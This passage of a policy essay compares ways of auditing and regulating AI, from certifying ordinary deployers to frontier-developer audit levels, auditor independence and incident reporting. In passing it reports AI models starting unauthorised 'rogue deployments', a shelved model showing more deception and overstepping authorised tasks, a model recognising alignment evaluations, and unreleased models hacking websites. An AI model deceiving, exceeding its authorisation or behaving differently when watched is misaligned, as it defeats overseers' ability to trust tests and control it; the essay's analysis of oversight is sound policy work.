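Here n is the number of answers the study would need if every answer were independent, m is the number of questions per firm, and ρ measures how alike one firm's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different firms) to 1 (all the same). Detecting a fall in wrong answers from 10% to 8%, with the same 80% power and 5% significance as before, requires an n of about 3,200. If ρ is 0.05, the regulator needs about 220 firms in each group.

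In the earlier calculation, detecting the same proportional fall in yearly incidents required 6,700 firms in each group. Asking each firm 200 questions instead of 50 would only reduce the number of firms needed per group from 220 to about 180, because extra answers from one chatbot reveal little about the others. Wrong answers matter less than actual harm, so the regulator should also track complaints upheld by an ombudsman.

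A shared model could still make the scheme look less effective than it is. If certified firms persuade a developer to fix a fault, the waiting firms that use the same model benefit too, which narrows the gap between the two groups. The regulator could put all customers of one developer in the same wave, but it would then have fewer independent groups to compare and would need more firms.

A lottery is harder to use in a voluntary scheme. The next best option is to match each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size that does similar work with the same underlying model, then compare how much each group changes. If wrong answers fall from 10% to 6% at certified firms and from 11% to 9% at their matches, the estimated effect is the four-point fall minus the two-point fall, or two percentage points. Certified firms may still be more careful than their matches, so the regulator should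 start testing at least a year before any firm certifies. If the two groups' error rates were already diverging before certification, the comparison is suspect.

### Four levels of confidence in an audit

No such trial is possible for catastrophes, so a scheme for frontier developers has to rely much more on what auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with deeper access than the last:

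| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | A claim this could support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system and its written reasoning, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company may have described the system wrongly or have riskier ones elsewhere |
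| AAL-2 | Several months | Also samples of training logs, safety documents, decision records and interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems may lie in areas nobody sampled, or staff may be hiding something |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and major decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Somebody may have tampered with the monitoring |
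| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also the hardware and buildings, at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | The company may have cheated in a way nobody has thought of |

These levels grade confidence in the audit, not the safety of a model. Suppose an AAL-2 audit finds that one developer often ignores its own release procedure, and an AAL-1 audit of its rival finds nothing wrong. A buyer who went by the higher level would choose the developer with proven problems. The rival may be no better, since its auditor examined much less. Any public summary should therefore give the auditor's conclusion next to the level.

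AAL-1's narrow scope is a serious weakness. An auditor could have spent three weeks on OpenAI's public chatbot in July 2026 and described it accurately, yet missed the internal model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "portfolio blindness". An accurate audit can also go out of date within days if the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. The proposal would tie each conclusion to a specific version and set-up, and downgrade it automatically after an important change.

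*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general, because auditors can already do it and it is better than relying on a company's own account. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. It recommends AAL-2, which might cost $1 million or more, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies whose systems were within three months of the best available at some point in the past year. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results.

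This is a reasonable starting point, but it is based more on what is feasible than on what would be sufficient. AAL-2 still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors, which is a big assumption when an honest result might delay a product worth billions. Several contributors to the proposal also work at organisations that assess AI or promote auditing, so they have some interest in the market for audits growing.

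The proposal's guess in January 2026 was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments began investing heavily straight away. AAL-4 would need logs that nobody can secretly alter and chips that can prove what they have run. Auditors would also need to account for almost all of a company's computing. At the speed assumed earlier, a developer that diverted 1% of its 100,000 chips for a month could carry out about 10²⁴ operations, twice what the small firm used to train its model for designing viral proteins. Records covering 99% of a company's computing could therefore still miss the training of a dangerous model.

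Some of the parts needed for AAL-4 exist. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their secrets, but they have tried it only on small systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* says AAL-4 would probably also need government involvement, partly because auditors would need legal authority and access to national security information.

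### The audits so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published much of the outside scrutiny so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. METR (2026) reviewed a later, similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after Anthropic shared an unredacted copy.

METR's May review (METR, 2026) is a good example of what an outsider can add. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the staff survey behind this argument was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

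METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down.

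Access varied a lot even within one company. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing. By October, Anthropic had also started giving a METR team access like an employee's and was working with SecureBio and Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

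Giving assessors deeper access has not always let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

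A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of this year's reviews look like AAL-1 by the criteria in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the ones with high access come closer to AAL-2.

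The disagreement over the threshold supports an objection in Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that people are discussing audits before the science is ready, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. An accountant can check whether a company has $5 million in the bank, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also describes how hard it is to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

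Cotra's objection is a good reason not to treat an audit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to delay audits. METR's May review found a counting error and a badly designed survey without any new science. Auditors can also check whether a company followed its own procedures. Developers should state their thresholds precisely enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed them.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. AVERI, the research institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, also plans pilot audits, though Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that auditing is not its main aim.

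Illinois's new law is the first in any US state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and starts in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

However, the Illinois audit checks compliance with a safety framework that each developer writes for itself, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, roughly what one AAL-2 audit might cost, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to comply.

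### Paying the auditor

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when a company pays its own auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as cases where auditors earned most of their money from a few large clients. It recommends that AI auditors' fees never depend on the result, but an auditor might still worry about losing next year's contract. Other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income as a threat to independence. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House agreement, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each client, which is above both thresholds.

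Auditors depend on companies for access as well as money. In its pilot, METR let companies withdraw silently at any point and did not contest many redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR says it made these choices partly because it needed good working relationships. Paying METR from another source would not solve this problem if companies could still refuse it access.

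The best remedy is probably for a public body to choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, with a legal right of access. AAL-2 audits of the six companies would cost $6 million a year at $1 million each, which is trivial for companies of that size. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires payment from another source only at AAL-3, but calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

A government might pick auditors for political reasons. The proposal recommends private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid giving one institution too much power. It suggests a body like the one that oversees American financial auditors, which could set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also choose auditors by lot from an accredited list, leaving less room for favouritism by the government or the developer.

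Working inside a company can also weaken an auditor's independence. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors mainly need access to people, because nobody can make sense of a million documents alone. He also warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. In the same article, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, as would a waiting period before they could take a job at the company.

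Chiodo also thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game". That seems too strong, because a full account of how a model gets past its safeguards could help criminals, and revealing a training secret could speed up a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can't check this from the redacted version, but a regulator that received the full report could.

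### Finding enough assessors

In fifteen interviews, Groves and colleagues found broad agreement that AI assurance requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. The interviewees disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs and who should accredit assessors. The interviews show that the field has not yet settled what a qualified assessor is, which makes it difficult to train more of them, but they can't be used to measure a shortage.

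The lower tiers would be short of assessors, and the upper tiers would be short of people with specialist knowledge. Suppose a baseline scheme certifies 46,000 firms a year, about as many as Cyber Essentials, and each assessment takes two days. At 220 working days a year, it would need about 420 assessors. If an AAL-2 audit takes ten people six months, auditing six developers in a year would need the equivalent of only 30 full-time staff. But some of those 30 would have to understand how developers train frontier models, and many people with that knowledge already work for the companies that need auditing. Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that it cannot audit a role it lacks.

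Groves and colleagues recommend certifying assessors in separate tracks, so that someone could qualify to assess lending systems without learning about pathogens. This would help the baseline tier most. For frontier audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor take responsibility and hire specialists for particular parts. Recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work but not lead the audit. This is a fair compromise as long as the auditor discloses their financial ties.

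States have started to regulate AI auditors. California will set up a register and ban unregistered firms from auditing AI, and Virginia is studying a licence, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Registration should keep out some incompetent auditors, but it could make the shortage of auditors worse at first. California could avoid a shortage like the Pentagon's by starting to register auditors some time before any law requires companies to use them.

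*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Even a well-qualified auditor should therefore treat good behaviour in a test as weak evidence and also examine records of ordinary use.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

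Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so OpenAI probably did find something it considered serious. But the announcement alone did not let outsiders check how serious it was, or how the company had reached its decision. An auditor could have found out more, depending on the level of access:

| What an outsider might ask | Evidence needed | Lowest level likely to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model really behave this way? | The model itself | AAL-1 |
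| Did OpenAI set its pass mark before seeing the results? | Dated test plans and decision records | AAL-2 |
| Did staff keep using the model internally? | Records of internal use | AAL-2 for a sample, AAL-3 for a full check |
| Did OpenAI release other models that had failed similar tests? | Results for every model | AAL-3 |

The last question matters most for judging the company. People hear when a company shelves a model that failed its tests, but a company has no reason to announce that it sold a failed model anyway. One well-publicised refusal to release a model is therefore weak evidence that test results usually determine what the company releases.

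OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). An auditor should check whether it passed the tests GPT-6.1 had failed, with the same pass mark. The auditor should also try new tests of the same abilities, because a developer may have trained the later model to do well on the old ones without fixing the underlying problem.

### Reporting incidents

An audit can't cover what happens after it ends, so every tier also needs incident reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists incident reporting among the common duties in California, New York and the EU. Illinois will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

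The two tiers should report different things. A lender could send its regulator the number of wrong decisions every three months, and the total number of decisions so the regulator can calculate a rate. A frontier developer should report each precursor within days, even if nobody was hurt. California's current definition does not require this. The developer's report should identify the model and its tools, the safeguard that failed, and whatever limited the harm.

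Reports must also reach the firms that can act on them. Suppose an update makes our lender's model reject more applications from women, and 40 other lenders use the same model. If our lender tells only its financial regulator, the developer may not fix the fault and the other lenders may not notice it. The scheme should also require the lender to tell the developer, and the developer to warn its other customers.

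To avoid discouraging reports, a regulator could be lenient with companies that report promptly and keep its heaviest penalties for concealment. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds a lesson from aviation, where good reporting depends on protecting people from retaliation when they speak up.

Auditors can estimate how many precursors a developer fails to report. Suppose a developer reports 40 in a year, and an auditor who searches its logs independently finds 20, of which the developer had reported 10. The developer reported half of the precursors the auditor found, so its 40 reports are probably about half of a total of around 80. The true total is likely to be higher, because both the developer and the auditor will tend to miss the precursors that are hardest to spot.

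## Deciding between one scheme and separate regimes

Some precursors to catastrophic harm will first appear at ordinary firms that use AI, where staff have little reason to recognise them. How a government organises its rules partly determines whether anyone who understands these precursors hears about them.

A single ladder would put every AI system under one law and one regulator, with our lender near the bottom and frontier developers at the top. Separate regimes would have different laws and assessors, and would place duties on different firms. A shared base would give everyone the same vocabulary, incident form and basic security requirements, and add a separate regime for frontier developers.

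The Pentagon's CMMC scheme is a single ladder for cyber security. The EU's AI Act is closer to separate regimes, because high-risk uses and general-purpose models follow different tracks within one law. The choice matters most for firms that are neither typical deployers nor frontier developers:

| Firm | Single ladder | Separate regimes | Shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our lender | A low or middle level | The law for deployers | The base, plus its financial regulator's tests |
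| A frontier developer | The top level | The frontier law | The base, plus the frontier law |
| The small firm with a protein model | Whatever level the trigger gives it, possibly a low one | Possibly neither law | The base, which could ask about biological models and send it for one test |
| A retailer running an open-weight model | A low level | The law for deployers | The base, with serious incident reports passed to the frontier regulator |

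### Shared models and shared controls

The best argument for a single tiered scheme is that the same model can cause both routine and catastrophic harm. Suppose somebody finds wording that gets a chatbot to explain methods of self-harm. The same wording might get it to explain how to grow a pathogen, if the safeguards against both requests work in the same way. A regulator responsible for both would have early warning of the more dangerous weakness, whereas a consumer regulator might treat the case as a complaint about one chatbot.

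This is a good reason to pass reports on, but it gives little support for putting both risks on one scale, because the specialist who receives the report needs to know how the safeguard failed and doesn't need the lender's pass mark.

Many controls also serve both purposes. Installing updates promptly and using multi-factor authentication protect a lender's customer records and a developer's model weights from the same opportunistic attackers. Basic security at ordinary firms also limits what a misbehaving model can do, since most of the models that reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026 got in by basic means. But the overlap is limited. Tests that use pairs of loan applications don't measure risks from pathogens, and a lender would waste money on an isolated network built to keep out foreign states.

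The "baseline plus" idea in NTIA's 2024 report came from a respondent, Guardian Assembly. It would set a minimum for every system and add duties for riskier ones. Other respondents wanted very different extra duties. A securities industry association asked for audits to focus on uses such as hiring, lending and insurance. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposed that frontier developers obtain certification in information security, safety culture and technical safety before release. NTIA did not choose between these proposals, and "baseline plus" is now mainly of historical interest.

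### Gaps and costs

Supporters of a single tiered scheme can also argue that splitting duties between regimes leaves gaps. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) points out that some uses of AI, such as educational technology, have no regulator in Britain, while misinformation affects many sectors. The small firm with the protein model could fall into a similar gap.

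However, a tiered scheme closes the gap only if it puts the firm in the right tier. If it sorted companies by size, the protein firm might receive a certificate for good passwords while nobody tested its model. A single law helps by making one regulator responsible for noticing the mistake, but a shared base could do the same if it named a regulator for any firm that no other regulator covers.

Merging the two regimes would probably bring modest savings. Suppose 46,000 ordinary firms each need two days of an assessor's time a year at $500 a day, for a total of $46 million. Auditing six frontier developers at $1 million each adds $6 million. If two regulators cost $20 million each to run and a merged one costs $30 million, merging saves $10 million out of a total of $92 million.

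These numbers are invented, but they show how easily the saving could disappear. A merged scheme may include requirements written for frontier developers. If those added half a day to each ordinary firm's assessment, they would cost $11.5 million and eliminate the saving.

### A handful of developers and thousands of deployers

Mitch and colleagues observe that other security regimes oversee thousands of organisations, while the small number of frontier developers could allow much closer, more tailored oversight. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) counts roughly five such developers and questions whether they need private assessors at all. Private assessors are useful when a government has too many assessments to do itself. With five developers, government staff could do the assessments, and no developer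 would choose and pay its own auditor.

The number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, so Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors may be reasonable.

The small number of frontier developers also affects which powers a government could sensibly have. A government might want to stop a developer releasing a model that could help kill thousands of people, but it would be unreasonable to make 46,000 firms wait for permission every time they updated a chatbot. A single law could give the regulator different powers at each level, but it would then need a separate chapter for frontier developers and would lose much of its claimed simplicity.

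The evidence also differs, because the lender's assessor can count past decisions and the developer's assessor mostly can't. A tiered scheme could require different evidence at each level, but a higher level would then no longer mean doing better at the same thing. A developer could hold level 5 for its protection against weapons misuse while its model treated women less fairly than a level 2 lender's model did. Most people would expect the higher level to be better in every respect.

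Secrecy is also harder to maintain with few firms. In the government-run regime that Mitch and colleagues describe, the regulator would publish a yearly summary of developers' security without naming them. In a scheme with thousands of members, a statement that one in ten had failed would identify nobody. If one of five developers had failed, each developer that passed would know that one of the other four had failed, and industry gossip could reveal which. A frontier regime therefore needs its own rules on publication, with the full findings going to the regulator.

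### Misread certificates and crowded-out risks

If a frontier developer advertised that its chatbot had "AI Assurance, Level 1", customers might reasonably conclude that the government considered the model safe, even though the assessor had checked only the company's passwords, updates and complaints procedure. If a single tiered scheme covered 46,000 ordinary firms and six frontier developers, almost everyone would encounter the badge mainly at its lowest levels.

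The Baker Panel found that low rates of minor injuries gave BP false confidence about explosions, and an AI company's managers could misread a basic certificate in the same way. Separate names for the certificates would help, because few people would mistake one called "Loan decisions tested for sex bias" for evidence about pathogens.

A frontier regime can create false confidence too. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries that politicians could pass a modest transparency law and treat frontier risk as solved. Having a separate regime avoids confusing the two kinds of risk, but people can still overestimate how much it has done about either.

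Frequent harms may also draw a regulator's attention away from rare ones. A joint regulator that received 10,000 complaints about chatbots and 12 reports of precursors to catastrophe would face daily pressure from newspapers and politicians over the complaints. After a frightening incident at a frontier developer, the pressure could shift to catastrophic risks, and the lender's customers might wait years for a review of their refusals.

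Separate budgets would reduce this problem, and they don't require separate agencies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would regulate only frontier developers but let Congress give the work to one department or divide it among several. Governments can therefore decide who has which duties before deciding how many agencies to involve.

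### Britain's division of work

Britain relies mainly on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors, so our lender would answer to a financial regulator. A separate government body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025, with a focus on security risks.

The Tony Blair Institute's paper, written with people from industry, universities and civil society, supported this split. It argued that regulators who know a sector are best placed to understand what AI does there. It also said that the testing institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten the institute's position as a trusted, independent technical body.

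The weakness of this arrangement is that different bodies hold the knowledge and the power. In 2024 many sector regulators lacked the money, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI. The government had given them £10 million to build up their capabilities, compared with £400 million for the institute until the end of the decade. These figures overstate the gap, since regulators also have their ordinary budgets and the sums cover different periods. Still, the gap suggests that frontier risks can draw attention away from common harms, even when different bodies deal with them.

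The institute has the expertise to examine a model but not a regulator's power to order changes. If a developer refused access or ignored the institute's findings, the institute would have to rely on persuasion or on another part of government.

The paper proposed connecting the two. Other regulators could use the institute's tools and test results, and a legal mandate would let the institute share information with them. If the institute noticed that a widely used model gave unreliable answers about people's finances, it could warn the financial regulator before 40 lenders discovered the problem separately. The institute could also design new tests based on harms that lenders reported. These links would do much of what a shared base would do, without requiring a common set of levels.

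### Regimes for frontier developers

Mitch and colleagues worked out in detail what separate regimes for AI developers might look like. They studied seven American security schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and described three possible compliance regimes plus a voluntary alternative. The table gives their ratings, with the last column reworded so that "high" means a heavy burden.

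| Model | Who takes part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Developers of high-risk general-purpose models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Volunteers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
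| Voluntary cooperation with government | Volunteers | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since none of these regimes exists, but they are plausible. A developer can avoid the federal procurement rules by giving up federal customers, and can leave an industry scheme that becomes too strict. Even the industry-run schemes in the study, which covered electricity and payment cards, ultimately depended on powers a government had authorised.

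All four models deal with security, such as preventing the theft of model weights, so none would catch unfair loan refusals. They help a government that has already chosen a separate frontier regime, but they can't show whether it should have chosen one.

A separate regime also doesn't remove the need for tiers. In the government-enforced model, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against states, while those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have to meet baseline standards and have a yearly audit. A frontier model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be in the middle tier, alongside models trained with as little as 1/800 as much compute.

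### The American blueprints of 2026

Proposals for US federal law in 2026 have mostly focused on frontier developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that it would not directly cover most deployers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the same week and covers only severe risks, such as cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. ARI's blueprint adds harmful manipulation to these risks, including influence operations by foreign states.

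OpenAI's plan and the draft act both give a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Department of Commerce.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Who checks them | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Suspends laws on developing models for three years |
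| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | CAISI before release, and private auditors every year | Overrides laws on the same frontier risks |
| ARI | Those with a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on training in the past year | Government examiners, perhaps joined by private ones later | Lets federal compliance satisfy state rules that are no stricter |

The draft act soon met opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors have since produced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which overrides less state law.

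The lender would have few direct duties under any of these proposals, but they might still affect it. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister expects developers' obligations to be passed on to customers through contracts. A developer might, for example, require every lender that uses its model to report certain failures. These contracts would create a rough version of the shared base, but with different forms and definitions for each developer. A small lender would probably have to accept whatever terms it was offered, while a large bank could negotiate sensible ones.

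Khan objects that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and other consumer harms. Khan considers this defensible, because catastrophes would cause the largest losses, but also convenient for a company that sells consumer products. Leaving those harms out is reasonable if another law deals with them. OpenAI does not say in its plan which law that would be, although the plan would leave states free to act on matters such as protecting young people.

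The plan would also override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects years of litigation over what that phrase covers. If a chatbot persuaded a teenager to disable the safety controls on a machine and somebody died, a state might treat the case as consumer protection, while the developer might argue that it was loss of control and that only federal law applied. Separate regimes always have a boundary between them, but overriding state law makes that boundary much more dangerous because a case on the wrong side may have no regulator.

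Timing could create another gap. Much of OpenAI's plan depends on tests, definitions and accredited auditors that do not yet exist. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws first, the old rules would disappear before the new ones worked. Mowshowitz is more favourable to the plan as a starting point but shares the worry about overriding state laws. He also doubts that fines of a million dollars, or even a billion, would make frontier developers comply.

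The proposals differ most on whether the government could stop a release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but could not block a model's release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from a slow or politically motivated agency. But as Khan points out, the rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suing a developer after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

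According to Khan, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in June, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. ARI takes a middle position, in which senior officials could halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. ARI's proposal seems the best of the three for a risk that may leave no time for a normal hearing, provided the officials have enough expertise to use the power well.

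ARI would build that expertise by having government examiners supervise each developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. Private auditors could help later, but the government would always decide itself whether a developer's safety framework was good enough. This would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which checks whether developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves. Compliance would also not be a defence in court, so a developer could not escape liability by passing an examination.

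### A consumer regulator at the frontier

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) normally deals with matters such as misleading advertising and unfair charges. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing material and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later.

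These demands show that consumer protection and frontier safety already overlap. The same internal records could show whether a company misled its customers and whether its safeguards would stop a dangerous model. The demands are a way to gather evidence and do not establish that either company broke the law.

The FTC's powers fit the first of those questions much better. It can investigate conduct that may be unfair or deceptive to consumers. The incidents that alarmed the government included unreleased models hacking websites, and the victims of an unreleased model are unlikely to be its customers. If a developer had promised strong safeguards it lacked, the FTC could argue that the developer deceived people. A developer that promised nothing would be harder to pursue, although the agency might still call its conduct unfair.

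Relying on consumer law alone would therefore encourage developers to say less about safety. Combining it with a frontier law works better. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, so a consumer regulator has specific statements to check and can punish the developer if they are false.

On the same day as the subpoenas, state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer law for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A federal law that overrode state rules on frontier safety would need to make clear that such lawsuits could continue.

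The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials set up to deal with AI. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence is also one of its leaders. This could help consumer and security officials share what they know. But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group has no statutory authority. The connection therefore depends on who holds which job and could end with the next appointment.

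Informal arrangements are also easier to suspect of bias. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC has not named the other companies whose staff it wants to question. If there were published rules on who investigates what, it would be easier to check whether the suspicion is fair in this case.

### Scoring the options

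The table scores each option from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). For cost, a higher score means a cheaper option. The scores are judgements, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the totals.

| Criterion | Single ladder | Separate regimes | Shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Quality of evidence | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Resistance to misreading | 1 | 4 | 3 |
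| Total | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The single ladder and the shared base score well on coverage because they give every firm at least some duties, so the protein firm is less likely to escape notice. Separate regimes score lower because that firm may fall under neither law.

A single tiered scheme is weaker on evidence because it has to compare things that have no common measure. Separate regimes can each use suitable tests, and the shared base adds reports from deployers. Those reports matter most for open-weight models. Khan notes that a developer can't observe incidents once others are running copies of its model, so the firms using the copies may be the only source of information.

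Separate regimes are probably a little cheaper, since ordinary firms only have to learn rules written for them. They are also the least likely to be misread. The shared base is slightly easier to misread because a frontier developer could advertise that it meets the basic requirements. The law could reduce this risk by requiring developers who advertise the basic certificate to give the result of their frontier audit alongside it.

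The shared base does at least as well as the single ladder on every criterion, so no choice of weights would put the ladder ahead. Its lead over separate regimes is less secure. If C, E, K and M are the weights on coverage, evidence, cost and misreading, the shared base wins when:

2C + E > K + M

With equal weights this is 3 against 2. Somebody who cared much more about cost and misreading than about coverage would choose separate regimes.

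The result also depends on whether anybody uses the deployers' reports. If the frontier regulator filed them unread, the shared base's score for evidence would fall to 3 and the two options would tie at 13. If firms also found the common form expensive to complete, separate regimes would score higher.

That could easily happen, because agreeing on common terms is difficult. CSIS finds that American states and other countries disagree about key definitions and scope. Khan cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A shared form should therefore ask for simple facts, such as which model was involved, what went wrong and what limited the harm, so that regulators can debate categories after they have the reports.

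A better-designed ladder could score higher than the other options. Raising its scores for evidence and misreading to 4 each would bring its total to 15. But it would then need different tests, different assessors and clearly different certificates for frontier developers. That would effectively make it a shared base with a separate regime, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether to put both in one law.

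### When each option wins

A single tiered scheme makes most sense in a country with no frontier developers. Suppose 2,000 firms there use AI for tasks ranging from answering customers' questions to deciding who gets a loan. Most of the harms the country can prevent differ in degree rather than kind, so one small regulator could set light requirements for the customer service chatbots and stricter ones for the lenders. The regulator would have to rely largely on other countries' audits of the underlying models, because it would have little power over the developers.

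The same kind of tiered scheme can work for deployers as part of a larger system. A lender and a shop with a chatbot can share one set of tiers, as long as it doesn't also cover catastrophic risks such as engineered epidemics.

Separate regimes are the better choice when a frontier law is ready and a common base is not. Five frontier developers should not go unregulated for years while thousands of firms debate details such as an incident form. The United States may be in this position. If Congress passes a frontier law first, the law should give the new regulator and consumer regulators a legal right to exchange evidence, and should leave ordinary consumer law unchanged. It would then be fairly easy to add a common base later.

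A shared base suits a country that already has most of the parts. Britain has Cyber Essentials for basic security, sector regulators for common harms and an institute that can test frontier models. It could add a common incident form, send serious reports to the institute and pass a separate law giving a regulator power over frontier developers.

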